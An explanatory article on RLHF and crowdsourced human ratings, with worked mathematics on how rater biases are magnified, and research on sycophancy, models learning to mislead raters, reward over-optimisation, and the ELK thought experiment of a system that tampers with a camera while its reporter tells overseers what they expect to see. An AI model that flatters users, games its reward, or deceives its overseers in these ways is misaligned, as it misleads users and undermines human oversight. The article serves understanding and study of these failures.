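# Crowdsourced human feedback for language models, its quality, and its bearing on truthfulness and alignment

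## How human ratings train and test language models

Crowdsourced human feedback is judgement about the output of language models, gathered in small pieces from many people, usually online. These people, called *raters* here, include paid workers, specialists with knowledge the developer needs, volunteers and ordinary users. Developers train models on the judgements, mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF adjusts a language model until its answers score well on a second model, which predicts what raters would choose. Developers also test models by asking raters which of two systems gave the better answer.

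Human ratings are appealing because no formula captures most of what people want from a chat assistant. Nobody can write a program that measures whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, but nearly anyone can read two answers and pick one. But raters pick the answer that looks better, and false answers can look very good. Researchers have therefore asked how far training on these choices makes models more truthful, and how far it only makes them more agreeable.

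### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

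The second answer was also correct, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. But it was longer, more polite and more guarded as well. The comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, not whether the rater knew the fact, looked it up or simply liked the tone.

A developer collects tens of thousands of such comparisons and fits a reward model to them. The usual way is to take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number. A prompt and an answer go in; a score comes out. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

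P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. Training then reduces a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point higher than the Zuma answer. The formula predicts that a rater will prefer it 73% of the time. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses the Zuma answer, whether by mistake or because of a different opinion, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training then pushes the two scores towards each other much more strongly than it would have pushed them apart if the rater had chosen the Ramaphosa answer.

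If 100 raters judge the pair and 73 choose Ramaphosa, each of those 73 labels raises the gap between the scores a little, and each of the other 27 lowers it by more. These effects cancel when the gap is about 1. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the raters' choices are, not how much better one answer is or whether it is true. If 95 of 100 raters mistakenly chose a confident error, the best-fitting scores would put the error almost 3 points ahead.

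In practice, most pairs get far fewer than 100 labels, often just one, so the reward model has to combine labels from similar pairs. If raters across the whole dataset lean towards longer answers, the model will tend to score an answer higher just for being longer.

To limit the effect of careless labels, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. This caps the predicted probability that a rater will prefer either option at 95%, so one wrong label adds at most about 3.0 to the training loss. Without the assumption, a label that contradicts a 10-point gap in predicted reward would add about 10. The adjustment accounts for random mistakes but not for errors that many raters share.

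Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 points to every answer's score would leave every prediction unchanged, and a high score has no meaning by itself. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than its rival. If two answers both name the wrong president, the rater must still choose one of them unless the form offers "neither" as an option.

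### From the score to a trained model

With the reward model in hand, a developer can do without the rater for a while. The training program feeds prompts to the language model, collects its answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times, at a pace that no workforce could match. In symbols, it looks for the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

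E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that π produces, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

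The penalty is used because the reward model only estimates what raters prefer, based on the kinds of answer they saw. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a restraint, a language model can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's flaws but are no better. This is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

The exact solution of the objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, so a smaller β magnifies the effect of a difference in reward. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1 point, as before, then at β = 1 the trained model gives the favoured answer in 73% of the cases where it gives either, which matches the raters' split. That share rises to 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1, even though more than a quarter of raters did not share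 the preference. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction, which is one reason a modest bias among raters can grow in the model.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the starting model.

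Training on human ratings starts with a model that can already answer questions. A language model trained only on internet text continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore first train it on examples of good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training became the template for later models, used about 10,000 examples for this first step, 33,000 prompts with answers for raters to compare, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

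### Raters and what they produce

The simplest way to find raters is an open marketplace. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or on Prolific, which caters to academic studies, a researcher posts a task and a price, and strangers choose whether to do it. Managed vendors such as Surge and Scale recruit and organise a workforce, agree on instructions with the buyer, and deliver finished labels. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models, so "crowd" is a somewhat dated word for them.

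Developers hire specialists for questions that need training to judge. *Thomson*, an August 2026 technical report on the further training of frontier models, describes experts who wrote questions only within their own field and only where they had a clear expectation of the correct answer. They were explicitly instructed not to let a language model write the questions.

Other raters are unpaid. OpenAssistant, an open project that the non-profit LAION organised in 2022 and 2023, asked volunteers to do all the work of writing prompts, writing replies in the role of the assistant, and ranking one another's replies. Users also contribute ratings, often without thinking of it as work. They can judge a single answer with a thumbs-up button, and some applications occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, as public voting sites do all the time. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT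 whose content is so similar that OpenAI would learn very little from a vote for either answer.

Users know why they asked a question, but often asked it because they didn't know the answer. Specialists may be able to check the answer, but they are usually judging a reply to someone else's question. Marketplace workers may not know the question's purpose or be able to check the answer, and may also be short of time.

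Raters also give different kinds of feedback. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Demonstrations are expensive, and the model can learn from them only what the writer can do. Comparing answers is easier, since people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores in some tasks and just as useful for training. Scores, say from 1 to 5, are still used, but mostly as extra information. Some methods combine these forms. In 2022 Anthropic had raters mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-step scale, then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training its reward model, so slight and strong preferences counted the same.

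Error labels are more detailed than comparisons of whole answers. A rater can mark each step of a mathematical solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a developer can use these marks to train a *process reward model*, which scores reasoning step by step. This catches right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which such comparisons can easily miss. A scoring rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Other people or models use it to grade answers that its author may never see.

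### From video clips to chat assistants

Researchers were already training simple agents from human ratings in the 2000s, but the modern method descends from 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well on many tasks as when they were trained with the true reward. About an hour of feedback taught one robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. The researchers were motivated partly by safety, because they worried that a machine pursuing a hand-written goal would achieve it without doing what people wanted. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. InstructGPT followed in 2022, with mixed effects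 on truthfulness, and then ChatGPT that November, which OpenAI said used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. The move to language made rating harder in a way the mathematics of the method does not account for, because a contractor can see whether a robot landed a backflip, but a rater often cannot tell whether a paragraph about tax law is correct.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

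Developers now use human ratings alongside signals that cost less or check answers more thoroughly. One is AI feedback, in which a language model chooses between two answers in place of a human rater. Anthropic named the practice in 2022 with Constitutional AI, where the judging model chooses based on a written principle. Its low price explains much of its spread. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent.

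In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without judges. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and the result is the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has taken a growing share of the computing effort since late 2024. Developers still use human preferences alongside it. For example, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model known mainly for its use of verifiable rewards, combined those rewards with reward models for general preferences.

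Rubrics break the quality of an open-ended answer into separate criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the judgments into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method and notes that it depends strongly on how good the judge is. The choice of criteria also matters. Lambert prints an example rubric for a prompt about five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria require exactly five objects, from different cultures and periods, with a sense of intrigue and an engaging style. One mentions accuracy along with good organisation, but none requires the judge to check that the artefacts exist.

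*Thomson* used rubrics to grade the quality of the reasoning and separate rewards with access to documents to grade correctness, because a judge that cannot look things up cannot reliably verify correctness.

People contribute to rubric-based grading at several points. In *Thomson*, experts refined the grading criteria before a model applied them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a common division of labour in which a model drafts the rubric, experts correct it once, and model judges apply it at scale. In one study it covers, sharing a rubric also made human raters agree with one another significantly more. Human comparisons can also help train a model to write rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the model writes rubrics for long research reports and earns a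 reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Two other rewards, for format and for quality as judged by a model, do not use human comparisons.

Specialists also help build tests. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models judge legal answers. Annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics. Either rules or a language model scored the answers, and an annotator then checked each resulting pair. The team kept only the pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed. This produces clean labels, but it also removes the cases where people and machines disagree, which readers might most want to see.

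The documents for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, are a sign that leading developers still buy plain comparisons. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data for reinforcement learning, chats that users submit with thumbs and feedback buttons or otherwise agree to share, data from employees' use of internal versions, and synthetic data from other models.

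Neither document states how much of the preference data came from people and how much from models. The summary gives a size only for the text corpus as a whole, more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments). Nvidia has disclosed more about the kinds of data it uses. Lambert cites several Nvidia models that combine human comparisons from Scale with AI feedback, and the company has released sizeable human preference datasets. But Lambert says the exact balance for the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has yet been released with all its human preference data and the method used to collect it. The public record therefore doesn't show whether human ratings are now marginal or still decisive.

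He guesses that AI feedback will not fully replace human feedback. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but has a lot of bias. The claim about human data seems too generous, because he also warns in the same textbook of raters who favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and replies that agree with them, which are biases in the ordinary sense of the word.

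### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and sycophancy

Whether ratings improve a model depends on what they were meant to improve, so four words that people often use interchangeably need to be distinguished. The South African question illustrates most of them.

*Truthfulness* means avoiding false statements, whatever the speaker believes. The answer "Jacob Zuma" was untruthful in 2023, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

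*Honesty* is stating what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs. If a model whose training text stops in 2017 names Zuma as South Africa's current president, it is wrong but honest. A model that represents Ramaphosa as the president but names Zuma is dishonest, even if Zuma has just returned to office. "Believes" is shorthand here. Researchers infer what a model believes from its internal states or from its answers to rephrased versions of the same question, and both inferences can fail.

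*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 60 are right, it is badly calibrated, however many facts it has learned. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often, and that in a surprising number of cases it stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

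*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. For example, a model correctly names Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, then apologises and changes its answer when the user insists that Zuma still holds the office. Comparisons are poorly suited to correcting this, because the person who holds the mistaken belief may also be the one who picks the better answer. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, a researcher who worked on the early OpenAI systems, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce the reward for flattery, but it would make long conversations hard to collect, since the person talking to the model has to pick an answer before the conversation can continue.

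## Theory: when rewarding approval rewards truth

Training on ratings can go wrong at more than one point, and the remedies differ. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. R\* is correctness, what the developer wants. R^human is the judgement of a rater, usually one person with limited time. R^train is the prediction of that judgement that training uses in its place, usually a reward model's score.

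Raters' judgments differ from correctness because raters rely on shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Checking correctness directly is usually too expensive to do in training, since it takes several experts working without a time limit or, for code, a thorough set of tests. The reward model's scores differ from the raters' judgments because the model generalises from a limited sample of their choices. It also learns the mistakes they share.

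How much harm over-optimisation does depends on where the error in the score came from. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story of Christiano's about an OpenAI model that developers trained to write text with positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored best, so the model came to write about a wedding party whatever the prompt. Anyone who read the output could see the fault and reject it. But if a false answer scores well because raters believe it, the people who are supposed to catch it will approve it. Collecting more comparisons can make the reward model better at predicting what raters approve, but it doesn't correct the raters' false beliefs.

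### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. A model could give the true, hedged answer that it doesn't, although someone who stops may lose muscle and gain fat. It could also give the false, confident answer that the body converts unused muscle into fat.

Some raters look the matter up, and they always choose the true answer. The rest go by how the answers read, and they choose the false one 80% of the time. If a share c of the raters checks, then

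P(true answer wins) = c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c

With 30% checking, the true answer wins 44% of comparisons. With 40% checking, it wins 52%. The two answers tie when 37.5% check.

A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the true answer a lead of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its winning share. That is −0.24 points in the first case and +0.08 in the second. Both leads are small, but training magnifies them, by an amount that follows from the exact solution of the penalised objective. To see why that solution is optimal, call it q:

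q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is q.

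If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the odds of the true answer after training are exp(lead/β), which equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. When β = 0.1, that power is 10. In the first case, the odds are (0.44/0.56)¹⁰, or about 0.09, so the true answer's share falls from 50% to 8%. In the second, the odds are (0.52/0.48)¹⁰, or about 2.2, so its share rises from 50% to 69%.

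| Raters who check | True answer wins | Lead in reward | True answer's share after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | −0.58 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help. With 30% checking, a single rater picks the true answer 44% of the time. The majority of 101 such raters picks it about 11% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than once in 10,000. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting, a larger jury is more reliable if each juror is right more often than not, and less reliable otherwise. More labels reduce the chance variation around 44% but do not raise the rate itself. The developer could instead get more raters to check, or make those who don't check harder to fool. Even with 30% checking, the true answer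 would win if the non-checkers chose the false one less than about 71% of the time.

The example leaves out a third possibility, an answer that is both true and confident. The raters who check would accept it, and the others would have no reason to prefer the falsehood. So when a model can give a plain true answer, rewarding approval mostly rewards truth. It can reward falsehood instead when the honest answer has to be hedged, or when the model can produce a convincing falsehood more easily than the truth.

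### When the user already believes the falsehood

Now suppose the user adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. A rater may prefer a reply that supports the user, which gives the false answer a second advantage. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the muscle question as an example and work out when training turns this preference into more agreement with false beliefs.

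They take prompts in which the user signals a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let a be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers it would give, and M_correct the same average over the corrections. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength; the formulas here keep the earlier meaning.) Then

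change in the probability of agreeing = a(1 − a)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Agreement rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. In the worked example with 30% checking, the formula gives a rise from 50% to 92%.

The factor a(1 − a) is small when the starting model nearly always responds the same way, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from the effect. But the model has to be very confident. With the reward gap of the worked example, a model that starts out giving the false answer 10% of the time ends up giving it 55% of the time, and one that starts at 1% ends up at 10%.

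Under weak optimisation (a large β), the condition depends only on average scores, so training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation (a small β), a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether agreement grows. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 corrections in 100 score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. At β = 1, training increases agreement. At β = 0.1, the rare high-scoring correction outweighs the agreeing answers, and training reduces agreement. A developer who tests for sycophancy at one value of β may therefore see the opposite effect at another.

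If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices exactly, the amount by which the average score of agreeing answers exceeds that of corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore have the lower average score. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score.

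Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if raters' preference for agreement is large enough relative to the reward model's error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a steady preference for agreement of about 56% is enough to guarantee the effect. They also construct a case where the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction.

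The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. To see whether the conditions arise in practice, the researchers took questions that contained a false belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. They scored these answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

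The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. On the other 30–40%, agreement may not be the only reason the agreeing answers scored higher. A model instructed to support the user wrote those answers, and a model instructed to be accurate wrote the correcting ones, so they may also differ in warmth or length, which the experiment did not control for. The reward models were also small by current standards, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

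The correction that the paper proposes is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = β log(M_agree / M_correct)

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the worked example it comes to 0.24, which cancels the false answer's lead and returns the model to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. They have not yet tested whether it keeps more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do.

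It is also a modest goal, because the result is only as truthful as the starting model. The penalty needs a detector that can tell when an answer agrees, which is difficult when the answer endorses a view through emphasis or selective framing. Training against a faulty detector would reward answers that agree in ways it misses. The formula also applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false, and it doesn't help with questions that nobody has checked.

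Shapira and colleagues also suggest that if part of the bias comes from raters who prefer answers that match their own opinions, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. This conjecture, which they did not test, bears on Schulman's question about separating the two roles.

### Correct labels may not be enough

In both analyses, a falsehood becomes more likely because too many raters choose it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training on human judgements can fail even if every judgement is right.

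"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to them. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look perfect. But to forecast that video accurately, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. The owner therefore adds a *reporter*, another part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

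To train the reporter, people supply answers for situations simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would fit this data perfectly. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in simple situations, because people believe the truth there. When a theft is too clever for anyone to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator has the lower loss, because it also predicts the mistakes.

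The same could happen with a chat assistant. Suppose raters reward correct answers on every tax question they can check. A model that states what it has worked out about tax law and one that states what a careful rater would accept would both get full marks. Their answers would differ only on questions too hard for the raters to check.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for data that would separate the two, using a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. The builder first proposes that a trusted person tamper with the vault in ways that would fool an observer, then label what really happened. A simulator of the observer would get some of these answers wrong. A reporter that makes the best possible inference from the video using human concepts would get them right, because the person who planned the trick thinks in those concepts too. But that reporter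 would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

The builder next gives people AI assistants to extend their understanding. The report assumes, for the sake of argument, that debate between AI systems and similar methods work as their inventors hope. The breaker answers that training a network to predict well may take much less compute than producing explanations people can follow. A future protein-folding model, for example, might take far less compute to train than one that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. Extracting some of the predictor's knowledge would then take more compute than a developer would be willing to use. Finally, the builder proposes searching directly for the best model of the world that people could adopt. The breaker's objection is that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". In that case,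 people could not use it to label anything they care about.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a different idea, which received an honourable mention in the contest for solutions. The video could look identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A simulator must answer the same way in both cases, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. This would count against a pure simulator, but it would not by itself guarantee honesty, since answers can vary with the hidden facts and still be wrong.

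Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. They do not claim that training would produce the simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that it would produce the translator, since the predictor already has a model of the situation. They show only that good performance on questions people can check would look the same either way.

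### Standards for what models say

Another response is to check statements directly against the facts and hold developers responsible for the result. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Truthful AI* for systems that talk to people about a wide range of topics. They worry most about falsehoods that a system produces because they achieve something, such as selling a product, and they call these lies even if nothing in the system intends to deceive. The confident answer about muscle comes close to their definition, since training gave too little weight to whether it was true and made it common because it won comparisons.

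They would make truthfulness the standard rather than honesty, because judging honesty requires finding out what a system believes, and a developer could defeat the test by building a system that nobody can interpret. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded both for stating a convenient falsehood and for stating only what it believes can do both by believing the falsehood.

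Since no system can be right about everything, the proposed rule forbids only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. Judges would consider what information the system had and what current AI can do, but not why the system made the statement. A claim that is more likely true than false could still break the rule if the system stated it with much more confidence than the claim deserved. The standard could rise as AI systems improve.

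Adjudication bodies would rule on statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could create them by law. For training, Evans and colleagues would use carefully chosen text and have people rate whether answers are true. In the worked example, asking whether an answer is true might be enough to make some raters check who otherwise wouldn't. An adjudicator with time and documents should do better, but is also human, and Evans and colleagues compare people judging a much more capable system with a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggest giving supervisors AI help and developing tools for reading a model's internal workings, and the argument about the vault applies to both.

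Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even a well-meaning body could turn the mistakes of its day into answers that every system repeats. Evans and colleagues would limit these risks by pursuing only egregious untruths, letting systems put forward unconventional theories, and not tying new rulings closely to old ones. The rules would not apply to human speech.

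These limits seem sensible, but they narrow what the standard can do. A body that rules only on egregious falsehoods does not rule on contested claims, and where raters disagree because their values conflict, there may be no fact to find. The standard also covers only false statements. As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, a system could meet it by saying nothing, or while misleading people with selected truths, so developers would need to test separately whether the system was informative.

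### The case for research on human feedback

Christiano (2023), who helped develop RLHF and co-wrote the argument about the vault, thinks the research was worth doing. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rate highly. Others hoped instead to write down human values formally, or to define a property such as having little impact on the world.

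He expects simple versions of his approach to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do sudden damage. But he thinks many possible solutions would still involve learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered even the basic method impractical, so they had little interest in fixing its deeper problems. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would study how it fails. More ambitious methods of supervision, including debate, use the same techniques.

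The theory supports part of this case. In the worked example, a model that only imitated its starting behaviour would give the true answer half the time. Feedback from a group of raters in which 40% check the answers raises that to 69%. On most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues scored, the reward favoured correcting the user. Human feedback can do harm when raters are bad enough, but it can also be better than no feedback.

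Critics reply that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano agrees that some bad behaviour looks fine, but answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak supervisors and have stronger ones check the results. He argues that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of systems that mislead their supervisors, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues is an example of such research. He also doubts that visible faults would push developers towards deeper solutions, since they would probably find another quick fix. His reply seems right about researchers, who can compare a model's answers with gold labels, but it is less reassuring for users, who usually have no such labels.

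Another complaint is that RLHF sped up AI development by making models more useful. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic said ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy public access and a stronger underlying model, and thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic later cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that such training was a poor substitute for RLHF, but was guessing how Microsoft had trained it.

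Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was believable as 2–5% of all AI investment, on the critic's broad estimate of $200–500 billion. Neither could measure how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward the arrival of human-level AI, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

They might agree on all of that and still disagree about RLHF, because its value also depends on when its deeper failures would appear. Christiano thinks that straightforward improvements have a good chance of aligning AI systems somewhat more capable than people, and that the most confusing problems can wait. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a reason to worry about waiting, since a method that relies on people not being outwitted could fail with little warning soon after AI systems pass human ability. Christiano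 doesn't defend all work on RLHF. He wants researchers to show which important failure each project addresses, and one of his examples is getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge the results and training has no other source of feedback.

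## Controlled experiments on what raters notice and miss

In the muscle example, whether the true answer won depended on how many raters checked the facts and how easily a confident tone fooled the rest. Experimenters can study both by planting errors in an answer or changing its tone, then seeing how the ratings change.

### Which errors lower a score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what goes into a single score for overall quality. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these answers, and the rest were human-written texts from the source datasets. The raters were native English speakers on Prolific with perfect approval ratings, paid a median of more than £13 an hour. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked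 each answer for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format, irrelevance, factual errors, misstating information from the prompt, and self-contradiction.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt did. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the study can't show whether raters care about them.

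Raters may have penalized factual errors lightly because they missed them, rather than because they didn't mind them. A refusal is obvious, but finding a factual error often takes a search. The error-marking group was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, while the scoring group was told only to imagine how happy they would be with the answer as a user. The error marks were also less reliable for facts. Raters' agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and noisy marks make an error look less important than it is. A reward model trained on such scores would learn a small penalty for falsehood whether raters missed the errors or didn't care about them, but the remedy would differ. Raters who missed errors need time or help, while those who didn't care need different instructions.

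Some evidence suggests that instructions help. The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and those scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues take this as a sign that checking for specific errors changes what people count as quality. But part of the difference probably arises simply because the same people supplied both the marks and the scores.

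Asking raters about truth separately doesn't fully isolate it either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below its rival more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to ignore the prompt when judging facts. Raters seem to have found more faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

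### Errors in a confident voice

In a second study, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. These told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and some prompts had no added instruction. Three separate groups of raters judged the resulting 1,500 answers for overall quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. A model told to sound authoritative might also make more mistakes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The results for factual errors, leaving out answers that refused the request, were:

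| Hidden instruction | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked about one error for every eleven the researchers found in those answers, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors raters marked.

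The 300 examples were spread over five kinds of prompt, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The gap between raters and researchers is too large to be explained by small samples, but the researchers who served as the experts had also proposed the hypothesis. They also combined several raters' marks by taking the most common verdict. One rater who looked up a fact could therefore be outvoted by three who hadn't, and the combined verdict may have missed errors that some raters caught.

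Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since people may also hear a good answer as a confident one. The hidden instructions give better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. Asking for assertiveness raised perceived quality slightly, and asking for caution produced the lowest scores of all. Still, Cohere's Command 52B earned good scores while sounding less assertive than its rivals, so an answer can please people without bluster. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.)

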